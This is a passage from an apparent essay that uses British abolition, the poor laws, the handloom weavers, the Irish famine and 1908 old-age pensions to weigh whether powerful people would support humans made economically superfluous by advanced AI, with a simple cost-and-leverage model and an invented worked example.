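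As in *Econocide*, Drescher denies that Britain was escaping from a failing system, and he treats the plan to end slavery as crucial to the greatest humanitarian achievement in history. This supports the argument from abolition, but what a government will do depends on the costs it expects, and some of those who voted for emancipation expected it to cost less than it did. Still, they can't have been very confident, because they voted £20 million to owners for a loss that would not happen if the theory was right. And when the theory proved wrong, Parliament did not bring slavery back. Britons were willing to pay more than they had expected, or at least unwilling to re-enslave hundreds of thousands of people to get their money back.

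An advocate for economically superfluous people could make no such promise. By definition, their work would be worth less than it costs to support them under any arrangement, so the case for protecting them would have to rest on concern for them or on fear of what someone might do.

### Stopping a harm and providing support

Abolition mainly required powerful people to stop doing certain things. Traders had to stop buying captives, owners had to stop flogging and selling people, and colonial courts had to stop enforcing the ownership of human beings. Freed people could then support themselves by their own work. In Jamaica, many already grew most of their own food on plots at the edge of the estates.

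Superfluous people might have to ask for much more than enslaved people did. A person who can't sell any labour needs an income, or enough land and energy to live without one. If machines can use the same land and energy more profitably, leaving people alone may not keep them fed, and someone would then have to give up resources for them every year.

A rough calculation shows how different the two demands are. A quarter of the £20 million was paid in government stock yielding 3.5%. At that rate, the whole sum would have earned £700,000 a year, or 17s 6d for each of the 800,000 people freed. A field worker earning a shilling a day would have made that in about three weeks. So even if the full compensation had been invested to support freed people, the interest would not have come close to feeding them.

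The two demands also differ politically. To reverse emancipation, a later Parliament would have had to openly pass a law making free people property again. A government can reverse a support programme by letting payments fall behind prices or tightening eligibility rules, and few people outside the affected group may notice. Supporters of a permanent programme also have to win again in every budget, whereas a campaign against a visible cruelty ends when the law changes.

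The distinction is not absolute. Ending the slave trade took continuing effort, including decades of British naval patrols. Superfluous people, for their part, would not necessarily depend on gifts. If they already owned land, or shares in the companies that owned the machines, protecting them would again mostly mean leaving their property alone. Their position would then be more like that of freed people with their own farms, although they would still need a state willing to enforce their claims against much more powerful neighbours.

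Superfluous people would have one advantage over the enslaved, which is that nobody would make money by keeping them in misery. There would be no equivalent of the West India interest, whose fortunes depended on slavery continuing. The opponents of protecting superfluous people would be those who had to pay for their support or who wanted the land they lived on. These opponents might care less about the outcome than planters did about slavery, though how much less would depend mostly on how much the support cost.

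### A worked example

The protection condition, m·B + L + K > C, makes it possible to compare the two situations. All the numbers here are invented, and amounts are in pounds per person per year. As before, the model treats owners and government as a single actor.

Suppose that each enslaved worker produces sugar worth £30 and costs £15 to keep, so the owner gains £15. Once free, the worker produces the same sugar for wages of £22, and the owner gains £8. Freedom therefore costs the powerful £7. It is worth £40 to the worker, and the powerful give the worker's welfare a weight of 0.05, so their concern counts for £2 in favour of freedom. The risk of strikes and revolts adds £3, and pressure from campaigners adds another £3. The total is £8, just above the £7 cost.

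Now suppose a superfluous person produces nothing and also costs £15 to keep. Support is worth more to this person than freedom was to the worker, say £100, because the alternative is destitution. With the same weight of 0.05, concern now counts for £5. Campaigners still add £3, but the group can no longer do harm by striking or rebelling. The total is again £8, short of the £15 needed.

| | Valuable enslaved workforce | Superfluous population | Superfluous population, cheap support |
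|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (m·B) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Group's leverage (L) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders' leverage (K) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Cost of protection (C) | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| Protected? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the powerful would pay only if m, the weight they give to these people's welfare, more than doubled, from 0.05 to above 0.12. In the last column, m is still 0.05 and nobody puts pressure on them, but they pay because machines have cut the cost of a decent life to £4. If competition for land and energy instead raised the cost to £50, concern alone would be enough only if m were above 0.5, and few societies have cared that much about strangers.

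The example also shows how being valuable worked against enslaved people. On richer soil, as in British Guiana, employers competing for free workers would have to pay £27 instead of £22. Freedom would then cost the powerful £12, and a total of £8 would no longer be enough. But a strike would also do more damage on richer soil. If the group's leverage rose from £3 to more than £7, the powerful would still free them. Being valuable helps such a group only if its leverage rises faster than the cost of freeing it.

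### The Jamaican rising of 1831–32

In the example, the enslaved have some leverage, but the argument from abolition assumes they had little. The best evidence against that assumption is the rising that began in western Jamaica on 27 December 1831. Its main organiser, Samuel Sharpe, was an enslaved man and a deacon in the Baptist church at Montego Bay. He planned what was essentially a strike, in which people would refuse to return to work after the Christmas holiday unless their owners paid them wages. Many of them believed that Britain had already freed them and that the planters were hiding this.

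The strike was well timed, because the sugar harvest began soon after Christmas and cane loses its sugar quickly once it is ripe and cut. A stoppage in those weeks could cost a planter much of a year's income. But Sharpe and his allies expected the planters to use force, so some of them had prepared to fight. On 27 December, rebels set fire to the Kensington estate in the hills above Montego Bay. The fires spread from estate to estate, and the strike became a rebellion that drew in roughly a fifth of the island's enslaved population.

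Regular troops and the colonial militia broke the main resistance within about two weeks. The rebels had killed fourteen white people. Soldiers and militiamen killed around 200 rebels in the fighting, and courts, many of them military, had more than 300 others executed. Property damage came to over £1.1 million, enough to buy 22,000 enslaved people at the average Jamaican price. The authorities hanged Sharpe in May 1832 and paid his owners £16 10s in compensation. A rebel's monetary value to an owner did not prevent his execution when public money covered the owner's loss.

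The rising failed completely as a military effort, but it frightened the government in London. Lord Howick, the under-secretary for the colonies and the prime minister's son, wrote privately to the incoming governor of Jamaica that the existing situation could not last much longer and that only emancipation would remove the danger. Henry Taylor, who worked on slavery policy at the Colonial Office, wrote in his autobiography that the rising had failed in its direct aim but indirectly dealt slavery a death blow. In the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton asked whether the British public would tolerate a war against people fighting for their freedom.

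The planters' revenge further damaged their cause. White colonists blamed the missionaries for the rising, and mobs destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels across the island. The authorities had arrested William Knibb, a Baptist missionary, during the rising. He later sailed to Britain and spent months describing what he had seen to public meetings and parliamentary committees. Many of his listeners were Baptists and Methodists themselves, and may have found the destruction of a chapel easier to picture than life on a sugar estate.

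### How much the rising mattered

Some historians treat the rising as decisive. The subtitle of Tom Zoellner's *Island on Fire* (2020) calls it the revolt that ended slavery in the British Empire. Eric Williams had similarly written in *Capitalism and Slavery* that by 1833 the only choice left was between emancipation from above and from below. Saunders makes the more moderate claim that revolts, particularly those in Jamaica, contributed significantly to slavery's end.

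The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques disagrees. In *Who Abolished Slavery?* (2010), a debate with other historians, he argues that scholars have greatly exaggerated what revolts achieved. Enslaved people had rebelled for centuries, often hoping to escape slavery themselves rather than to abolish it, and outside Saint-Domingue their revolts had almost never brought general freedom. On this view, the decisive cause of abolition was an anti-slavery movement in the ruling country. Drescher also attributes abolition mainly to British public opinion. He points out that the later rebels in British colonies killed remarkably few white people, which made it easier for abolitionists to defend them.

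Comparison with earlier risings supports Marques on one point. Tacky's revolt of 1760 killed more white people than the rising of 1831, and it led to harsher laws. Thousands of people rose in Demerara in 1823, also with limited demands at first, but emancipation was still ten years away. The rebels of 1831 were no stronger militarily than their predecessors, but by then Britain had a large organised movement that could turn their punishment into a scandal, and a reforming government already under pressure.

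But the rising was still a major cause. Until then, the government was trying to improve slavery by regulation, and the West India interest could argue that delay was the safe course. The rising made delay look dangerous. The movement would probably have won without it, but later and perhaps on worse terms. Nobody can say how much later, because the election of 1832 followed so soon that its effect is hard to separate from that of the rising.

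The protection condition adds L and K as if they were independent, but in 1832 each made the other larger. The rising gave the campaigners evidence and urgency, and the campaign made it politically damaging for the government to answer another rising with more hangings. Taking away the leverage of the enslaved would therefore have weakened their defenders too. The premise that they had little leverage is true in the sense that they could not have won alone, but Britain could not safely ignore them.

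### Strikes and revolts after automation

Sharpe's original plan would have no force under advanced AI, because a refusal to work hurts an employer only if the employer wants the work. Freed people in the Caribbean had already met a milder form of this problem. In the thirty years after emancipation, workers in Trinidad and British Guiana organised a series of large strikes, and planters and officials responded by importing 96,850 indentured labourers from India, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative. Machines would be a more complete substitute than these labourers, who needed food and wages and could also refuse to work.

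People could still damage property, burning data centres and power lines as enslaved rebels burned sugar works. How much leverage this gave them would depend on how well machines could guard the property and how quickly they could repair it. During a partial transition, people in the few essential jobs that still needed humans might have great power to strike on everyone's behalf. Under advanced AI as defined here, that power would be nearly gone.

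Revolt would also become harder to organise. Sharpe spent months building support on different estates, often under cover of prayer meetings, and the authorities learned of the plan too late to prevent the rising. A state with cheap automated surveillance might have found him within days. To suppress the rising in 1832, the authorities also needed soldiers and militiamen, who had to be paid and transported and could be killed. The government therefore had to consider how many more such campaigns it could sustain. Drago and Laine's doubts about revolt in an age of autonomous drones are especially relevant here, because the same machines could put down each new rising at no greater cost.

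A hopeless protest can still change the minds of people who see how the authorities treat the protesters. Knibb's testimony worked this way. It didn't require the rebels to have military strength, but it did require witnesses who were free to travel and an audience with some power over the government. It may also have depended on the brutality of the repression. Machines that could stop a protest without killing anyone would be far better for the protesters than the Jamaican militia was, but witnesses would have much less brutality to report.

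## How Britain treated people whose labour was in surplus

Some workers in Britain and Ireland, unlike the enslaved, did work for which there was little demand. Machines were undercutting weavers, many farm labourers in the south of England had no work in winter, and when the potato crop failed in Ireland, landlords did not need many of the people who lived on it. In the two decades after emancipation, Parliament had to decide how much help to give these groups.

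### The handloom weavers

In the 1780s and 1790s, spinning machines made yarn faster than weavers could use it, and a man with a handloom in his cottage could earn a very good living. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that a cotton handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. After allowing for prices, weavers in 1820 earned about a quarter of their peak wage.

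Overcrowding in the trade must explain much of the early fall in handloom weavers' wages, because in 1813 Britain had 212,000 handloom weavers and only about 2,400 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and other work was scarce. The number of weavers rose to 240,000 by 1820 and had hardly fallen by the early 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, and by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, said the supply of labour was out of proportion to the demand for it and saw the power loom as an important new cause.

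The weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage. A Commons committee unanimously rejected the idea in 1808, and Lancashire cotton workers petitioned for it again in February 1809. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Davies Giddy moved to dismiss their petition, arguing that this would be a kindness because the sooner they lost hope, the less time and money they would waste. The Chancellor of the Exchequer agreed that the request was impossible but thought that dismissing it would look harsh, so the House left the petition on the table. Hardly any weavers could vote, and the law forbade them to bargain collectively. In August 1819 troops violently broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them weavers, who had gathered to demand parliamentary reform.

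By 1834 the weavers had respectable allies. Hansard records three petitions from the Bolton area that March: one with 10,000 signatures, one from magistrates and clergy, and one from 45 manufacturers. A select committee recommended regulating wages, and in 1835 John Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, he described a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned 5s 6d for a longer day. Charles Poulett Thomson, the president of the Board of Trade, accepted that the weavers were suffering but replied that a minimum wage would make their distress much worse and would have to extend to every other trade. The House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill.

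William Gillon, who supported it, reminded Thomson that Parliament had voted £20 million to the West India proprietors. He challenged the minister to propose the same sum for the weavers and offered to second the motion, but Thomson did not take up the offer.

The objection to the bill itself was reasonable. Another member, John Bowring, pointed out that a higher legal wage for handloom weaving would have encouraged manufacturers to buy more power looms. He thought no wage law could have saved the weavers of Dacca in Bengal either, many of whom had starved when cheap English cloth took their markets. But Parliament could have helped in other ways, for example by cutting taxes on food or paying weavers to retrain. In an 1837 debate recorded in Hansard, one member complained that government agents were arranging mill jobs for farm labourers while weavers applied to the same mills without success.

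In the same debate John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and the weavers' most persistent advocate, said five years of appeals had brought them no redress, and warned that this neglect was behind the growing demand for the vote. Parliament did set up a commission of inquiry. *The Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian William Cunningham, quotes one commissioner's conclusion that the weaver's best friends were those who would help him move to other work. The advice was sound, but older weavers had little chance of following it.

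### The New Poor Law

Under Acts of 1598 and 1601, English parishes taxed local property to support people who could not support themselves. According to the economic historian George Boyer, by the late seventeenth century most of those drawing weekly parish pensions in many places were sixty or older, and women far outnumbered men. Real relief spending per head rose by 84% between 1696 and about 1750, in large part because pensions became more generous. These pensioners had little work to offer, no vote and no realistic means of revolt. English ratepayers still supported them for generations, which needs explaining if the powerful support only those they need. It may have helped that payers and recipients lived in the same parish, and that many payers could imagine needing a pension themselves.

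Relief for healthy adults had more to do with self-interest. Total relief spending peaked at 2.7% of national income in 1818–20, and Boyer, in *Politics and Welfare*, attributes part of the increase to grain farmers, who needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Large farmers dominated the vestries, the parish bodies that administered relief. They laid off workers in winter and left the parish to feed them, so shopkeepers and family farmers paid part of the cost of keeping a workforce nearby. Labourers got winter relief partly because farmers would need them again at harvest, as the leverage argument would predict.

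Economists, including David Ricardo, attacked the system for discouraging work. Ricardo understood the effects of machinery better than most, and wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour. Yet he wanted to abolish poor relief gradually, so that the poor would learn to rely on their own efforts.

Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830–31, and in 1832 the government appointed a royal commission on the poor laws. Its report led to the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, or New Poor Law. In the central passage, reprinted by the Victorian Web, the commission argued that if paupers lived as well as the poorest independent labourers, labourers would give up work for relief, and those who kept working would become less industrious and earn less. It concluded that life on relief must be less desirable than life on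 the lowest wage, a principle that became known as "less eligibility".

The workhouse put the principle into practice. A healthy man who asked for help would get it only if he and his family entered an institution with strict discipline, tedious work and separate quarters for husbands and wives. If he refused, the authorities would assume he could manage without help. With this "workhouse test", officials would not have to judge who was really in need. The commissioners found that workhouse inmates generally ate better than labourers at home, so the deterrent had to come mainly from confinement and discipline.

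The commissioners did not propose to let anyone starve, and wrote that refusing relief to a person who could not find work was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind". The same House of Commons that had voted for emancipation the year before passed the bill on second reading by 319 votes to 20, according to FEE.

Real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, and its share of national income fell from 2% to 1.1%. Historians disagree about how strictly local officials applied the workhouse test. Many kept helping people in their own homes, partly because keeping a family in a workhouse cost more. The relief system survived the cuts, and in 1841 officials still counted 1.3 million people on relief, or about 8% of the population.

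A later cut needed no new law. In the 1870s local officials in England and Wales, encouraged by central government, set out to reduce relief outside the workhouse. The number of people receiving it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. Parliament had given many working men in the towns the vote in 1867, but this did not prevent the cut.

### The famine in Ireland

Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801. About three million of its people, mostly labourers and very small farmers, lived almost entirely on potatoes. A fungus destroyed about a third of the crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846, and it returned in 1848. Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, estimates that about one million people died, or one-eighth of the population. He calls this an informed guess, because Ireland did not yet register deaths. Infectious diseases such as typhus and dysentery killed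 more people than starvation did.

Lord John Russell's Whig government, which took office in July 1846, first relied on public works. Labourers built roads for wages, and local taxpayers shared the cost with the Treasury. By the spring of 1847, the works employed 700,000 people, one in twelve of Ireland's population. The works failed to stop the famine because wages were too low, the jobs often did not go to the neediest, and hungry, badly clothed people had to work outdoors in the worst of the winter.

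The government then tried giving food away. At their peak in the summer of 1847, its soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, more than a third of Ireland's population. Ó Gráda notes that deaths seemed to fall while the kitchens operated, though thin gruel was a poor diet for people already weak from hunger. The programme cost about £1.7 million, or roughly 11 shillings for each person it fed at its peak. It showed that the state could afford to feed most of the hungry.

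It also started late and stopped early. The government began closing the public works in March, but many kitchens did not open until June. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, blames the delay on resistance from landlords and on Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official in charge of relief, who insisted on correct procedure. The kitchens closed in August and September with part of their budget unspent, because food prices had fallen and ministers wrongly believed the famine was over. According to RTÉ, many in government had also disliked free food from the start because they feared people would come to depend on it.

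An Act of June 1847 moved the cost of famine relief to local taxes in Ireland, where many districts were deep in debt. Times Higher Education's *The Treasury's fatal choice* describes the new poor law as the end of exceptional government measures against the famine. Starving people now had to rely mainly on the workhouses, where about a quarter of all famine deaths occurred. According to The Victorian Web, unrest followed when the government pressed for payment of the poor rates that autumn, and the government sent about 16,000 extra troops to Ireland.

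The Act also contained the quarter-acre clause, proposed by William Gregory, a member for Dublin from a landowning family. Anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the rest before receiving relief, so a family that accepted it lost the means of feeding itself the next year. Many landlords wanted fewer small tenants, because they could make more by letting larger farms for grazing. Landlords lost up to a third of their rents during the famine, but Ó Gráda finds that higher prices for produce that needed much land and little labour, along with more punctual rents, later more than made up for the loss of population. Landlords could therefore prosper without the people who had died or left, even though those people had been productive enough to pay rent.

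### Seven million pounds and twenty million

The historian Peter Gray puts government spending on Irish famine relief at about £7 million between 1845 and 1850, less than 0.5% of British national income over those years. The government originally intended much of this as a loan. People at the time contrasted the amount with the £20 million paid to slave owners in compensation. That compensation came to about £25 for each person freed, while famine relief came to a little over £2 for each of the three million people who depended on the potato.

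The contrast is partly unfair, because compensation was a single payment that bought off powerful opponents, whereas nobody in 1847 knew how long the famine would last or what it would cost. Still, three more seasons of soup kitchens at the 1847 price would have cost about £5 million. If they had saved only 100,000 of the people who died after the kitchens closed, the cost per life would have been about £50, the average price buyers had paid for an enslaved person in Jamaica.

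The government also had more difficulty raising money in 1847 than this suggests. *The 1847 Financial Crisis and the Irish Famine* (2024), in the Journal of Liberal History, argues that a deepening financial crisis severely limited the government's choices. The historian Charles Read makes a similar case, summarised in the Irish Times (2023), that ministers cut back relief because they feared that borrowing to import food would cause a run on the Bank of England's gold. Ó Gráda has called the same policy "doctrinaire neglect".

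Read's explanation fits 1847 best. The panic had passed by early 1848, but people in County Clare were still dying of the famine in 1850 or even 1851. In February 1848 the government proposed raising income tax to cover its deficit, then dropped the plan after British taxpayers protested. Their protest helps to explain why money stayed short, but it also shows how little people with influence over the government were willing to pay.

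Private giving also declined. Quakers, who had been prominent in the campaign against the slave trade, raised money and ran soup kitchens, and many other Britons donated. Early in 1847 Queen Victoria issued a letter asking churchgoers to give, which raised about £170,000. A second letter that October raised only about £30,000, although the need was still enormous. Ó Gráda calls this change of mood compassion fatigue.

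### Pensions for the old in 1908

Sixty years later, the same Parliament agreed to support people who were too old to work. The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 gave up to five shillings a week to poor people over seventy. The money came from general taxation, and pensioners collected it at the post office without having to enter a workhouse. By 1914 nearly a million people were drawing a pension. The Act also covered Ireland, where everyone who qualified in the first year was old enough to have lived through the famine.

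Most of these pensioners had no labour that employers wanted, and the majority were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections, though by then about 60% of men could. Many working-class voters had parents to support and expected to grow old themselves, and the Liberal government was losing by-elections to the new Labour Party. In the protection condition, the pensioners' own leverage, L, was small, but K, the leverage of people who sided with them, was considerable.

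Votes only partly explain the pension. Most working men who could vote in 1908 had gained that right by 1884, a generation before pensions were introduced. In the meantime, social investigators had documented how many respectable workers ended their lives in poverty, and public opinion had turned against treating poverty in old age as a personal failing. Some of the older attitude survived in the Act, which excluded people who had habitually failed to work when able and, at first, those who had recently received poor relief. Still, the pension shows that a state can take on a permanent and expensive duty to people whose work it doesn't need.

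### Doctrine, prejudice and the vote

Ireland had 105 seats in the Commons while the enslaved had none, so weaker formal representation cannot explain why the Irish fared worse in these comparisons. But few of the rural poor could vote, and landowners held many of the Irish seats. Representation of this kind could even harm the poor, as it did through Gregory's clause.

Prejudice against the Irish made British opinion less generous, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason why relief for Ireland fell short, because prejudice against Africans did not prevent emancipation. Ó Gráda writes that the British elite showed little compassion, and that some ministers saw the blight as God's remedy for overpopulation. But *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation*, by the historian Padraic Scanlan, shows that mainstream abolitionists also accepted slave owners' claims that Black people were suited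 to sugar work and needed white managers.

Economic doctrine explains more of the difference. Emancipation fitted the belief that people should work for wages in a free market, and free food seemed to contradict it. Scanlan's *Rot*, a book on the famine, argues that the relief effort itself rested on the idea that only markets and wage labour could save the Irish. A review in History Today calls his charges familiar and asks whether there is more to the story. History Ireland's *The triumph of dogma* describes officials and economists who believed that Ireland could support several times its population if landowners were made to employ the poor. They did not regard the Irish as permanently surplus, and they thought too much relief would delay the reforms that would make everyone better off.

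It is hard to infer m, the weight the powerful give to a group's welfare, from what they spend, because a minister who sincerely believes that relief harms the poor may refuse it even if he cares about them a great deal. The doctrine behind the workhouse would also make no sense under advanced AI, because relief could not tempt people away from jobs that did not exist. But the doctrine suspiciously often recommended what taxpayers wanted anyway, and the Commons did agree to pay £20 million when the West India interest asked for it.

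None of these groups was entirely superfluous. Handloom weavers still sold cloth, English labourers still brought in the harvest, and Irish tenants still paid rent. People whom machines had made entirely superfluous would have less to bargain with, though they might also be much cheaper to support. Britain should also be judged by the poor law, not only by its worst failures. Some form of that law lasted from 1598 until 1948, and for most of that time the people it supported had no vote.

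Even so, moral concern strong enough to end slavery did not sustain adequate support for people in need. Relief in Ireland depended on Parliament continuing to pay after the public lost interest, and the soup kitchens lasted one summer. In England, concern for the poor kept a minimum of support in place for centuries, but ratepayers decided how low it would be.

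## The power held by the campaigners

Unlike the handloom weavers and the Irish poor, the enslaved had a national organisation of better-placed people set up to fight for them. All its members could petition Parliament, and some could vote an MP out. In the protection condition, K is the harm that a group's defenders, such as these campaigners, can do to the powerful. The larger K was, the less British abolition shows about what the powerful would have done out of concern alone.

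### Committees and petitions, 1787–92

The committee that Clarkson and Sharp founded in London in 1787 worked through "country correspondents", trusted contacts in provincial towns, many of them Quakers. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, uses the committee's minute books to describe how this worked. The committee sent out pamphlets, and the correspondents circulated them and alerted the local press. The correspondents also organised petitions when the committee wanted them. By August 1788 the committee had printed 76,758 copies of its publications.

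Petitioning suited a movement whose supporters mostly had no vote. Every British subject had the right to petition, whereas only Parliament could extend the right to vote (Huzzey and Miller, 2020, *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*). But a petition did not oblige Parliament to act. According to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*, about 100 petitions against the slave trade arrived in 1788, and the planters, merchants and shipowners sent their own. The Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, then began an inquiry into the trade, and the London committee immediately stopped encouraging people to petition.

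The 1792 petition campaign was the largest yet against the trade and five times the size of the one in 1788, but a minister with patronage and the unelected House of Lords defeated it. More than 80% of its 519 petitions were open to ordinary inhabitants, compared with half in 1788. Over 13,000 people signed in Glasgow and over 9,000 in Edinburgh. On 2 April Wilberforce asked the Commons to end the trade, and Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had the word "gradually" added to the motion. Mullen (2021) explains in *Henry Dundas* that Dundas managed Scottish politics for the government and used patronage to control a personal party of MPs. The Commons later chose 1796 as the date for abolition, but the Lords opened their own inquiry and postponed the matter.

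### How many people signed

| Year | Aim | Petitions | Signatures | Population of Great Britain | Signatures as share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | About 100 | No reliable total | 9.5 million | – |
| 1792 | End the British slave trade | 519 | Up to 390,000 | 10 million | 4% |
| 1814 | Stop France reviving its slave trade | 861 | 755,000 | 12.5 million | 6% |
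| 1833 | End slavery in the colonies | 5,020 | Nearly 1.25 million | 16.5 million | 7–8% |

The population figures are approximate. Seymour Drescher estimated the 1792 signature total from the 44 petitions whose size he could establish, and Jones thinks his estimate is slightly high. Since women did not sign that year, the estimate would mean that about one adult man in six or seven signed.

These numbers were large compared with the electorate. *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) cites estimates of 344,000 to 450,000 voters in England before the Reform Act of 1832, and 620,000 to 800,000 after it. The comparison is inexact, because the petitions also came from Scotland, Wales and Ireland, and some people signed more than one. Even so, most of those who signed in 1814 or 1833 can't have had a vote.

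The totals also show how well the campaigners were organised. The average petition of 1833 had only about 250 names, and up to 2,200 of the petitions came from religious congregations, mostly Protestants outside the Church of England. Even if chapels were manufacturing petitions, as critics could reasonably say, an MP facing an election had reason to worry about a chapel that could gather 250 names at short notice, because it could probably gather votes as well.

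### Sugar, strikes and fear of disorder

The campaigners also had some power as consumers. In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar and rum, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 did so. That was about 3% of the population, so British demand for sugar fell by about 3% if they had previously eaten an average amount. Sugar was already so expensive then that the corporation of York asked its MPs to look into the price. Planters who could sell at such prices probably hardly noticed the loss.

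The boycott helped recruit supporters, which Jones concludes mattered more than any direct economic effect. Households that gave up sugar were reminded of slavery at meals, and their guests were likely to ask why there was no sugar. Clarkson thought that the boycott pamphlet prepared people to sign petitions, and in Edinburgh two eminent opponents of abolition joined the local society after reading it.

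Industrial workers signed petitions in towns such as Sheffield, Bolton and Leeds, but the campaign did not ask them to strike. Their labour helped the cause indirectly, because industry created large towns full of newspapers, chapels and clubs, and the wealth of these towns made it hard to justify leaving them without MPs. But in April 1792, when the Commons voted for gradual abolition, Liverpool's journeymen carpenters discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended, according to a letter from the mayor cited in Drescher's *The Breakthrough 1787–92*.

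Fear of disorder worked against the abolitionists at first. After the French king's execution in January 1793, opponents could present any popular movement as the start of a revolution. The London committee stopped meeting for seven years. In 1805 it considered holding a public meeting, but the West India interest had just called abolitionism "a remnant of Jacobinism", meaning French revolutionary extremism, and the committee dropped the plan within two weeks.

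### The vote of 1807

The campaign that finally ended the slave trade was therefore quiet. In March 1806 the committee asked selected supporters to write separate letters to their MPs, without revealing that anyone had prompted them. In 1807 it lobbied members and answered the West India interest in the press, but organised no petition drive. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced the bill as a government measure in the Lords, which had blocked abolition for fifteen years.

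The bill passed easily in both Houses, by 283 votes to 16 in the Commons. Patrons still controlled many of the seats in Parliament, and few members can have feared losing their place over the slave trade. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* also credits abolition to supporters inside Parliament rather than to mass support. Great popular pressure had produced only a delay in 1792, but the immediate ban in 1807 came after very little visible pressure. The change in who held office seems to have mattered more than the number of people who signed petitions. This vote is the best evidence in the history of British abolition for the view that elites can act from conviction.

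Voters had not been entirely silent, though. In the general election of November 1806, Quakers and Methodists in Yorkshire canvassed for Wilberforce, and Henry Lascelles, whose family owned plantations in Barbados, withdrew from the contest. Jones thinks the state of the cloth trade hurt Lascelles more than the slavery issue did. But Walter Fawkes, newly elected for Yorkshire, and the member for Kerry both told the Commons that they supported abolition out of duty to their electors.

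Drescher sees these elections as evidence that public opinion still drove abolition. Jones replies that the London committee organised much of what looked spontaneous, and that the movement was less widespread than Drescher suggests. Both agree that public opinion had some influence. The committee wanted MPs to believe that it could rouse the country again, and many MPs remembered 1792, so the threat could have had an effect even though nobody carried it out.

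The final step also ended less of the trade than it seemed to. By Jones's account, a royal order of 1805 had already outlawed about two-thirds of the British trade, and the act of 1806 against supplying foreign territories went further. The large majority for the ban doesn't prove that everyone in it felt strongly. In June 1806 only 114 members voted for a resolution against the slave trade. Some of the much larger number who voted for the ban eight months later may simply have been siding with a government that was sure to win.

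The ministers' own conviction is harder to explain away. Grenville had little to gain from the bill, and that same March he gave up office over another principle. The king demanded a promise that the ministers would stop trying to ease legal restrictions on Catholics, but Grenville refused and the government resigned. If abolition had come up a few months later, it would have faced a different cabinet. The concern of powerful people was enough to end the slave trade while they held office, but slavery itself, which was far more expensive to end, lasted another twenty-six years.

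In 1814 public opinion and economic interest favoured the same policy. The peace treaty with France allowed the French to continue their slave trade for five more years, and in London 39,143 people signed a petition against this in four days. Both Houses of Parliament asked the government to change the terms, without a vote. British planters had no reason to object, since they had lost their own supply of captives and did not want their French competitors to regain theirs.

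### Pledges and the election of 1832

Emancipation required more pressure. In July 1830 the Methodists' national conference encouraged members to vote only for candidates who opposed slavery. Henry Brougham, a Whig lawyer, won a seat in Yorkshire that summer with the help of anti-slavery societies across the county. In November he presented 355 petitions to the Commons at once, 283 of them from Yorkshire, according to Hansard's *Colonial Slavery*. The Commons received 5,484 anti-slavery petitions that winter and spring, more than in 1833, but the government still would not commit itself.

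After this failure the campaigners put more effort into influencing elections. In June 1831 the Anti-Slavery Society, the movement's national body, set up an Agency Committee to send lecturers, most of them paid, around the country. In six months they spoke in 173 towns in the south and west of England. George Stephen, one of the committee's leaders, estimated that the number of local societies grew from 200 to 1,200 within a year. Jones can't confirm the estimate but considers it reasonable, given how many petitions followed.

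Local societies then asked candidates whether they would vote for the immediate and entire abolition of colonial slavery. The Agency Committee supplied this standard question, and some societies published the answers. In the Staffordshire Potteries, the society also asked voters to sign a promise to support no candidate who refused to pledge a vote for abolition. The MP for Carmarthen, who had come to believe that enslaved people lived better than British labourers, announced that he would not stand again.

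In December 1832 the campaign recommended 217 candidates in nearly 150 constituencies. The historian Roger Anstey, whose figures Jones uses, counted 134 pledged members elected in England and Wales and perhaps 78 more from Scotland and Ireland who favoured immediate emancipation. The often-quoted total of over 200 pledged members combines these two groups. The combined group made up about a third of the House, while the number of West Indian supporters fell by half, to about twenty.

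The campaigners used this position to press for a bill, but they could not dictate its terms. When they heard that the government's plan would fall short, 339 delegates from local societies met in London in April 1833 and marched to Downing Street. The plan that Edward Stanley announced in May included twelve years of apprenticeship and a £15 million loan to the planters. Thomas Fowell Buxton's amendment to cut apprenticeship to one year failed by seven votes, and Stanley then cut the twelve years by about half. But the loan had become a gift of £20 million, which many delegates thought indefensible. With a third of the Commons, the campaigners could make it very hard for ministers to do nothing, but to pass anything they still needed the votes of men who cared more about property.

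The pressure also had to reach the colonies, because the Act left much of the detail to colonial legislatures. Planters dominated Jamaica's legislature, which passed a law with harsh punishments and strict rules against vagrancy. In July 1835 the governor, Lord Sligo, wrote to an ally in Britain asking for an anti-slavery demonstration that would help him restrain the planters. He evidently thought the planters would take him more seriously if they believed British voters were watching. Renewed agitation in Britain later helped to end apprenticeship early.

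### What women could do without the vote

Women took part in the campaign in large numbers but could not vote, so their role helps test whether the campaigners' power depended on votes. In 1792 newspapers called for petitions from women, but nobody organised one. Women could still decide what a household bought, and Jones suggests they may have brought their male relatives into the movement.

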